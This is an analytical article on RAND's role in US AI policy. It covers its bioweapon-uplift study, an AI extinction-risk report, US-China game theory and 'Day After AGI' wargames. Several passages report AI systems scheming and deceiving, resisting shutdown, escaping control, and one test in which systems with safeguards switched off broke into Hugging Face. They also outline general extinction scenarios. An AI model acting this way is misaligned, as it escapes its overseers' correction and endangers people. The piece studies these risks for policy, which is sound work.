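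He thought Politico had made ordinary work sound like a conspiracy, since RAND has advised policymakers for decades and "it is literally what we do". This is a fair reply to the suggestion that RAND should not have advised the White House at all. But outsiders can reasonably want to know which institutes supplied text for a government order and who paid them, especially when the advice did not come through a public contract.

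Cruz's letter is unreliable on several details. It described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he had left nine months earlier, and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. Cruz also described section 4 as a plan to control speech. The section's rules on labelling AI-generated content come closest to that, but its reporting requirements cover weapons, hacking, security and models that escape control. Cruz was right that a private institute had helped to write public policy, and RAND did not deny making recommendations.

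The order left out licensing, which Alstott and Matheny had both promoted, publicly or privately, that spring and summer. If RAND drafted much of section 4, it either failed to get the measure it most wanted or accepted that the president could not provide it.

### The House Science Committee's objection

RAND's relationship with NIST caused a separate argument. In the same week as Politico's article, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the money or explained how it would judge the applicants' work.

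According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body*, the letter did not name RAND but referred to one of its reports. The members wrote that organisations in the field often failed to support their claims, and that some "hide behind secrecy" or cited research that lacked robust review. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

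This complaint was stronger than Cruz's because it came from both parties and did not depend on anybody's motives. A new testing body needs to show that its methods are sound. RAND says it subjects its research publications to exacting quality checks, but that congressional testimony such as Alstott's is not a research publication. His claim about biological attacks, whether or not it was true, was unsupported, which was the sort of problem that concerned the committee.

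### What survived

In April 2024, a RAND paper that Cruz quoted in his letter warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress pass something more permanent. Congress did not, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to report under it, and the Commerce Department's unfinished rule lost its basis.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept the job of testing American models, by agreement with their developers, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also got the job of assessing foreign models, and that September it published a critical evaluation of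 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

DNA screening also outlasted the order in some form. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the Biden framework, which kept the idea of screening but not the existing rules.

In December 2025 Trump returned to reporting requirements with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Biden's reporting rules were meant instead to inform the federal government about dangerous models. A national standard could do that too, but depending on its terms, it could also replace stricter state requirements with weaker ones.

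The current federal policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. Officials are to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether its unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of systems such as power grids.

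Defense One (2026) reported that the administration asked for 90 days in an earlier version, but dropped it two weeks before the signing after companies complained. It also reported that the final order forbids agencies to require licences or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's. The new framework goes further by letting officials examine the model itself, while Biden's order entitled them only to reports about it. But it is much weaker in that companies can refuse.

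The same month, Trump directed the national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly (Hecht, Barron and Teo 2026, in *AI*). His combination of faster military adoption and voluntary testing is close to Biden's memorandum of October 2024, although the two presidents described their policies very differently.

It is unclear how voluntary the new system is in practice. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, citing national security. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, criticised these grounds as vague and asked whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models had played a part. Alstott had wanted the government to be able to hold back a dangerous model after an independent assessment. The administration has shown that it can restrict a model, but Congress has not set out what evidence officials need first.

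## What did RAND's research find about whether AI could cause a catastrophe?

In January 2024 RAND reported that the chatbots of 2023 had not measurably helped people plan a biological attack. In 2025 two authors writing for RAND concluded that newer models could help. That year three RAND researchers also tried to show that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, but they could not rule out the threat.

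### A test of 2023 chatbots

In RAND's panel discussion *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jeff Alstott said that the historical barriers to making biological weapons had been information and knowledge. Chatbots might lower these barriers, or they might only repeat what a search engine would find. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not.

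About a dozen teams of three played terrorists or other non-state attackers. Each team received a realistic scenario and wrote a plan for an attack. Some teams could use the internet and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while others had only the internet. RAND used two models but did not name them. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The teams could not use printed sources or the dark web, both of which real attackers would probably have.

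Two of the teams knew about relevant operations but little about biology or language models. Another specialised in jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model gives answers its developer trained it to withhold.

Expert judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale for whether the biology and the operation would work. According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, plans made with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made with the internet alone. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant. The p-value for the average difference was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big in 64% of such experiments.

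DailyAI noted that no team came up with a workable plan. The chatbots gave some troubling answers, but Mouton and colleagues found that these mostly matched information already on the internet.

This was awkward for Alstott, who had told the Senate four months earlier that AI models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks. He may have had other models or other kinds of help in mind, but RAND's controlled test did not support his claim. RAND published the result anyway, which is some evidence that its leaders' worries did not determine its findings.

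The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Working backwards from the p-value with a standard significance test gives a plausible range for the true average effect, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8 (a rough calculation, not RAND's). So these two models probably didn't give attackers a large advantage on average, but they may have given them a small one.

Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was in each team, in a passage quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A diligent biologist could easily affect a team's results more than a chatbot did. They suggested that future studies use more models and more researchers, and do more to even out differences between teams.

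An average may not be the best measure, because one capable group is enough to carry out an attack. The jailbreaking team got the highest score in the study, but there was only one such team, so it's impossible to tell whether it did well because of the chatbot or because its members were good at planning.

### What changed with newer models

Mouton warned at the time that future models might close the knowledge gap that existing ones had not. The study did not measure how far short the models fell, so it gave no basis for estimating how long this would take.

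Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They thought that safety assessments had relied too much on the idea of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain in a laboratory and find hard to put into words. They believed that people can write down much more of this skill than the assessments assumed, and that people without formal training have sometimes managed difficult technical tasks from written material. They wanted better benchmarks, built around the main steps an attacker would have to complete, but added that benchmarks might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

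The two studies measured different things. Brent and McKelvey examined newer models, but their examples show what a model can explain, not how much more a person achieves with it than with a search engine. Mouton and colleagues used a comparison group, but they tested older models.

In July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* reported on later controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. It described the change as happening within months, over successive generations of models. These trials are the best reason not to rely on the 2024 result, which was about tools that have since been replaced by much better ones. But like the 2024 study, they scored plans, and someone with a good plan still has to get the materials and make the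 biology work.

RAND's later work on the subject has mostly been about what to do. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop for about 25 experts that RAND held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. RAND's starting point was that scientists and policymakers did not fully understand how capable frontier models were in biology, or how much harm they might make possible. It also thought the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, was poorly suited to AI because governments had written it long before frontier models existed.

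In January 2026 RAND and Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, brought together 22 AI researchers, biosecurity experts and others for the workshop described in RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*. Small teams looked for ways to stop an attack at different stages, from the AI model's abilities to the supply chain. That August RAND published a report with nine strategies against people who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) called the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop the right safeguards.

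RAND also returned to its old method of running games with officials and experts. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The capabilities proposed afterwards included better disease surveillance, early warning, intelligence work and monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads. Such exercises can't show how likely such a pandemic is, because the designers assume that the virus exists. They are more useful for identifying what a government would need in a pandemic but doesn't have.

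### AI beside asteroids and supervolcanoes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, Congress listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. These examples did not include AI by name. Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It also told FEMA to plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe and to test the plan in an exercise.

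In the 2024 assessment, RAND's researchers covered the five named threats and chose AI as the sixth. They found that global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably rise further in the next decade. They expected the risk from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets to stay the same or fall. They grouped AI with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as risks that were growing and depended heavily on what people did.

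In the assessment, RAND did not judge all these threats likely to end humanity. For example, it concluded that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, and it reached the same conclusion in its extinction report the following year.

AI differs from the other five risks because much of its danger comes through them. The researchers thought it could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, as well as create risks of its own. If a terrorist started a pandemic with a chatbot's help, the deaths would count under both AI and pandemics, so adding up the six risks would count some catastrophes twice.

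Uncertainty was also a much bigger problem for AI than for the natural hazards. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and geologists can date past eruptions, so both can estimate how often a disaster of a given size happens. No such record exists for AI. In line with RAND's approach to deep uncertainty, its researchers recommended more study to narrow the uncertainties that evidence could reduce, and planning that allows for the rest.

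For example, a supervolcano, a large asteroid and a nuclear war could all put enough material into the atmosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests. A government that can feed people without a normal harvest is better prepared for all three, whichever is most likely. The same preparations would do little about loss of control over AI. FEMA's job is to help people recover after a disaster, but an AI system working against them might prevent them from recovering.

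The assessment put AI on an official list beside nuclear war, but this is weak evidence that the US government considered the two equally dangerous. RAND was carrying out Congress's order for a study of a broad range of threats.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a study of human extinction from AI because he and his colleagues take big threats to humanity seriously, although pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he explained that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician doubted that forecasts of AI extinction, which often put the chance at between 0% and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. The team decided to work out how AI might cause extinction. Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published the result in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk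 from Artificial Intelligence*.

RAND's researchers hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not count. They also studied only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would ever want to. Most of the argument about existential risk from AI, including Carlsmith's, is about whether AI systems would seek power against people's wishes, so the study addresses a fairly small part of it.

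One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, but failing to find one in three attempts does not prove it. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis easier to defend, because a scenario could be plausible without being conclusive.

**Nuclear war.** RAND's researchers considered three ways in which AI might cause a nuclear war, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length. A government might include AI in its chain of decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive leaders, either with disinformation about an enemy or with false technical signals. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, probably by hacking them.

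The team thought some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to make all the usable farmland radioactive. Fires in the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, though they thought it could cause a horrific war.

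**Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and the RAND team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. To leave fewer than 3,000, a pandemic would have to kill all but about one person in 2.7 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost that deadly, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. The hardest part would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves after noticing the pandemic. The team could not decide whether engineered pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

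**Geoengineering.** The team judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

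The strongest of these gases trap over 20,000 times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide over a century, so 300 million tonnes of them would have about the same effect as 150 years of the world's present carbon dioxide emissions.

The authors wrote that this scenario "does present a true extinction threat" and might falsify their hypothesis. They kept the hypothesis because they could not see what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to build and run an enormous chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors, and it was unclear why an AI would do this better than a government.

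The RAND researchers also accepted that an attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not need to be as deadly if something else killed the survivors, and a small, scattered population could die out in the next natural disaster. This is a serious limitation of their analysis, because they judged each method mainly by whether it could cause extinction on its own.

### The four things an AI would need

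Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over important physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching nuclear weapons.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

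The last requirement arises because AI runs in data centres that need electricity, spare parts and repairs. In the pathogen scenario, the team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down as people died, before the AI could reach the survivors. To avoid this, an AI would need enough capable robots to run power stations and factories.

Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody would build a system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. Developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had seen models scheme and deceive. More signs of the second ability have appeared since he wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes how OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for a test and its systems then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took information from its database, though that is still far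 from running a chemical plant.

The first requirement is the most doubtful. RAND's researchers argued that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for those three. But Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator would kill people as a side effect of using the material around it. The report did not study that kind of extinction.

### What if the AI thinks of something else?

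The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND's researchers had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. It added that they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. A person in 1800 who listed every way to destroy a city would not have thought of the atomic bomb.

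One reader replied in the comments that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should name a strategy the report had missed. The request is fair, but nobody can meet it if the worry is about methods that people cannot foresee. In 2026, the Los Angeles Times quoted Vermeer making a similar point. He called predictions of AI extinction "better understood as prophecies" and said they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He is right that this makes the predictions unreliable, but it doesn't make the risk small, and his own conclusion about methods nobody has thought of would be untestable too.

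RAND's list of four requirements answers this objection better than the three scenarios do, because the requirements don't depend much on the choice of weapon. An AI with an unknown weapon would still have to act in the physical world, avoid being stopped, and keep its power supply running after the engineers were dead. The list is less reassuring about the distant future, when robots may be able to do the engineers' work.

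The Observatory's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AI trying to eliminate humanity could gain control first, then kill everyone over as long a period as it liked. Gaining control might not require many deaths. The Observatory gave the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population.

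The example makes this look easier than it would be. Germany had an army in the country, and the Dutch had already been fighting it for several days, so the bombing was only one reason they surrendered. The occupation also ended after five years. An AI would need some equivalent of the soldiers and police who enforced German rule, though the Observatory suggests that it could hire or manipulate people.

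But the report's conclusion depends heavily on the order of events. An AI that first took control without killing many people could keep engineers working until it had robots to replace them, which would meet the fourth requirement. Isolated survivors would also be less of a problem for an AI that already governed everyone else. The RAND team studied a sudden attack on a population free to resist, which is probably the hardest way to cause extinction. Bostrom would call a permanent loss of human control an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

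The Los Angeles Times column went further than the report when it said the RAND team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out. The team did not conclude this about pathogens, and it called geoengineering a true threat. The column also argued that everything AI does results from human activity, as when OpenAI switched off its own safeguards. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it does not guarantee that people will be able to stop a more capable system after making the same mistake.

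### What the extinction report recommended

Vermeer advised reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would make extinction less likely whether or not AI was involved. He also supported research on AI safety, and argued that even people who do not believe in the extinction risk should support it because it would prevent smaller and more certain harms. The Obama White House similarly argued in 2016 that the government should do much the same things whether or not the risk was real.

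Vermeer rejected shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argued that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, and that they care a great deal. This is the weakest part of his case. Somebody can want the benefits very much and still prefer to wait for them, because people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Matheny had used that reasoning in 2023 to argue for caution about publishing powerful models. Vermeer's argument works better against a long or permanent shutdown, which would sacrifice far more of those benefits than a short pause.

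The Observatory criticized the authors' approach as "wait and see." This is unfair to their recommendations on weapons, chemicals and disease, which governments could act on immediately. The criticism is more reasonable for AI itself, where they proposed research and responsible development but no limit on what companies could build.

### Did RAND change its mind in 2026?

Two RAND reports attracted attention in 2026 during a new public argument about extinction. Axios covered the August report with nine strategies, which is about biological weapons. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, discussed but did not name a report on existential risk and coexistence with AI. The site's writer found at least the first half of the report full of decision trees and unexplained assumptions, but thought its proposals sensible. These were to make sure new AI systems are safe before building them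 or releasing them widely, and to give public institutions a say in the decisions.

This was probably *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), although the description is too brief to be certain. Predd and colleagues want a world in which people live alongside advanced AI and keep meaningful control over their own affairs, with enough stability between rival states to make this possible. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the paper's central ideas as agency and optionality, meaning that people should be able to direct their own future and keep their choices open. On the March 2024 panel, two of the paper's authors, Benjamin Boudreaux and Edward Geist, had given different answers about whether AI was an existential risk.

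Predd and colleagues reached a different judgement from the extinction report mainly because they asked a different question. They were concerned with whether people would lose control, which could happen without anyone dying, while Vermeer's team asked whether AI could kill every human. RAND has not replaced Vermeer's conclusion, and his remarks in 2026 were, if anything, more sceptical than before.

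Moon, who helped write the extinction report, has since worked on that gradual loss of control. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that governments and organisations track how many people are in "decisive coalitions". In voting theory, these are groups that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. For example, if a committee of five people decides by majority and three of them always follow an AI system's advice, the AI decides every vote even though all the members are human.

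Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could go back to having people make decisions. That requires keeping people who know how to do the work, which becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. A bank that has not assessed a loan by hand for ten years may have no staff who can. This kind of decline can happen without any AI intending harm, and the only one of the extinction report's four abilities it might require is control over important systems.

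In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) examined how the law could reduce such harms, including loss of control. They consulted 24 experts using the Delphi method, RAND's Cold War technique for collecting expert opinion. They advised decision-makers to concentrate on promising measures that do not need the federal government. For the near term, they suggested organised programmes for disclosing flaws in AI systems and legal protection for the researchers who find them. Alstott had asked the Senate in 2023 for similar protection for companies and government.

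## How did RAND analyse the rivalry between states over advanced AI?

RAND's researchers mostly treated advanced AI as a problem between rival states, and they borrowed many of their ideas from nuclear strategy. They worried that the United States and China might go to war over AI whether or not an AI escaped human control. Some of them doubted that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which much of the argument for racing assumes.

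### AI and the nuclear balance

RAND began this work before Matheny arrived. In May and June 2017 it held three workshops where nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, concentrated on AI that is very capable but still makes mistakes. They set superintelligence aside because they reasoned that it would either save humanity or destroy it, and that nuclear weapons would be only one of many ways it could destroy humanity.

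Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move around by road or rail, because an enemy can't easily find them. AI could weaken this protection by combining data from many sensors:

1. One country gets better at tracking the other's launchers, or appears to.
2. The other country fears losing its missiles in a first strike.
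3. It builds more weapons, or prepares to fire as soon as it detects an attack.
4. In a crisis, a false alarm or a misread manoeuvre starts a nuclear war.

This sequence, in which no AI launches anything, is an example of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe later called structural risk. It could happen even if the tracking didn't work. Geist and Lohn thought a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked.

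An attacker that found a launcher would also have to destroy it. A truck driving at 40 km/h moves almost 7 km in ten minutes, about the flight time Geist and Lohn assumed for a missile fired from a submarine. RAND calculated that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby, and from very close range even conventional weapons might work. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers, a limit that inspectors could check more easily than software.

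The workshops also discussed AI that advises leaders in a crisis. An enemy could corrupt its advice by tampering with its training data or with the information it receives. But AI could make early warning more reliable, and so prevent false alarms like the one in 1983, when a Soviet system reported an American attack that wasn't happening.

Most people at the third workshop doubted that arms control could work for AI itself, and some thought it would require measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. At the second workshop, several AI researchers had pointed out that only a few factories made the necessary chips, which might make some control possible. The export controls that Chhabra and Buchanan later worked on relied on the same bottleneck.

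### Five national security problems

In March 2025, Jim Mitre, then head of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, asked senators to imagine that an AI company had announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers on demand. His statement to them, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), summarised a paper he had written with Joel Predd. The table adds the incentives that RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) identified for each problem.

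| Problem | What might happen | American and Chinese incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables the enemy's ability to hit back | Conflict, competition and cooperation |
| Systemic shifts in power | The countries that adopt AGI best gain economic and military strength | Competition and cooperation |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI teaches people without training to make dangerous weapons | Cooperation |
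| Artificial entities | An AI acts on its own, perhaps against its makers' wishes, and resists being switched off | Cooperation |
| Instability | Fear of falling behind leads to an arms build-up or a pre-emptive attack | Competition and cooperation |

Loss of control is part of the fourth problem, and Mitre did not mention extinction. This made the subject easier to raise with a military audience, because people who think rogue AI is fantasy can still worry about the other four problems.

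A policy that addresses one problem with AGI can make another worse. In a May 2025 interview with RAND, Mitre said that a Manhattan Project for AGI, a government programme on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, made perfect sense for anyone who wanted the United States to stay ahead. But China might respond by racing, which would increase instability. A moratorium until scientists were sure they could control AGI would deal with the danger of a rogue system, but China or another country might use the time to get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

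Mitre's objection is stronger against an American moratorium than against one that China also joined and that each side could verify. He also advised against designing a strategy around any single problem, which is sensible if the five problems are about equally bad. But under Bostrom's way of grading risks, a permanent loss of control would be worse than a war from which humanity could recover.

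RAND's analysts expected American and Chinese interests to overlap most on the risks of nonexperts using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and of AI systems acting with their own agency, because neither country could manage those dangers alone. They saw a small precedent for cooperation in the two countries' November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

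### Why would two countries sabotage each other?

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) applied game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to a race between the United States and China. His first model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player has a reason to act against the other even though both would do better by cooperating.

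In this simplified version, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage its rival, without knowing the other's choice. The points are illustrative and do not come from Root. They combine economic growth with advantage over the rival, and the American score is listed first.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

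If China cooperates, the United States gets 3 points by cooperating and 4 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by sabotaging. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose it and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing its choice alone.

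Root then added wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and found that each strengthened the incentives to compete. Repetition usually encourages cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma because a country that sabotages its rival in one round can expect punishment in the next, but AGI might end the game before the punishment comes.

Suppose each country cooperates until the other sabotages it, then sabotages in every later round. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, a country expects 6 points in total from steady cooperation and 5 from sabotaging immediately. If the chance is only 20%, it expects 3.75 from cooperation and 4.25 from sabotage.

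### What does a shared risk of catastrophe change?

In his last extension, Root added risks that build up for both countries, including misuse and misaligned AI. He found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation, as the same game illustrates.

Suppose a country that chooses sabotage also cuts corners on its own safety, which adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 100 points, so each country that chooses sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 points on average.

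| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States sabotages** | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

Cooperation is now better for each country whatever the other does. With these numbers, that is true when a saboteur adds more than 1 percentage point to the risk. If a saboteur adds only half a percentage point, a country still does better by sabotaging a cooperative rival, scoring 3.5 points rather than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

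Much depends on whether a second reckless country adds to the danger. If one is enough to create all of it, mutual sabotage takes only 2 points from each country and leaves both with −1. The United States would then still cooperate if China did, but if China sabotaged it, it would do better to sabotage China in return (−1 rather than −2). Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are both stable, so each country needs a reason to trust the other.

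*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about pausing AI development. In its main model, only the winner's AI can cause doom, and doom must be certain for pausing to be the only stable outcome. If a misaligned AI built by the loser could also cause doom, pausing is the only stable outcome for a much wider range of probabilities.

Governments act on the risk they perceive, so leaders who think the chance of catastrophe is negligible are still playing the first game, even if they are wrong. Persuading one government of the danger may not be enough, because its rival may still prefer to race.

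In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon examined how two rivals might hold back when neither can see what the other is doing. They concluded that fear of a shared catastrophe would deter some cheating, but that a country cheating simply to reach AGI first would stop only if it expected to be caught. They found that a government cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping a promise if it does not know what its own AI companies are doing. They recommended registers of computing power, licensing, audits and incident reports, partly so that a country could offer such proof.

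In 2023, Alstott and Matheny asked for licensing mainly to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Sytsma and Moon later gave another reason for licensing, which might appeal to officials who care more about China than about terrorists or rogue AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage, and the alternative

Others hoped the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Under MAIM, a country would not try to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by secretly spoiling its training runs or physically attacking its data centres.

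Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat was not credible because neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. Without credibility the threat would not deter, and a country that tried to make it credible might start the war it wanted to prevent.

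Mueller and David Frelinger, who began at RAND as a nuclear analyst, offered a different plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt, and to develop defences against new military uses of AI. An enemy would then gain less by attacking, and American leaders would have less reason to panic at news of a Chinese breakthrough.

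The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons before they could use them. By the late 1960s each had enough weapons that could survive an attack, so a leader who received a warning could wait and check it. Frelinger and Mueller want to give leaders similar time during the transition to AGI.

They reject the idea that the race must end with a single winner dominating the world, but their plan does not aim to slow AI down either. Mueller told RAND (2026) in a podcast that the race was like shooting rapids, where a big part of the task is to survive. He thinks governments have only limited control over how fast the technology moves and cannot see far ahead.

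Rideout has the advantage that the United States can start it without China's agreement. Its weak point is the assumption that governments can do little about the speed of development, which is hard to reconcile with other RAND work. Sytsma and Moon studied how rivals might hold back together, and Geist and Lohn had reported the idea of controlling chips eight years earlier. People who fear extinction would also object that resilience helps only if a disaster leaves somebody able to recover. Mueller acknowledged that his focus was geopolitical and that AI raised other concerns.

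### The "Day After AGI" games

RAND also asked people to act out AI crises in two-hour games called "Day After AGI". In each game, 10 to 16 players take the parts of the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads them through a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players recommend a response, learn how the crisis has developed, and then recommend another. Notetakers record what the players want to know and what they wish the government had prepared.

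RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations. Besides the exercises on an AI-generated virus, RAND has published results from three other scenarios.

| Scenario | Games | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles; nobody knows who did it | A week later, investigators blame AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading worldwide |
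| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, including job losses | The campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure |

The Robot Insurgency scenario is the closest to the loss of control that existential risk researchers fear. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for fighting around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could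 hardly do all of these at once, so a wrong guess in the first few days could be disastrous.

Some measures seemed useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. The players also wanted a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down everything. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as it had in the second turn.

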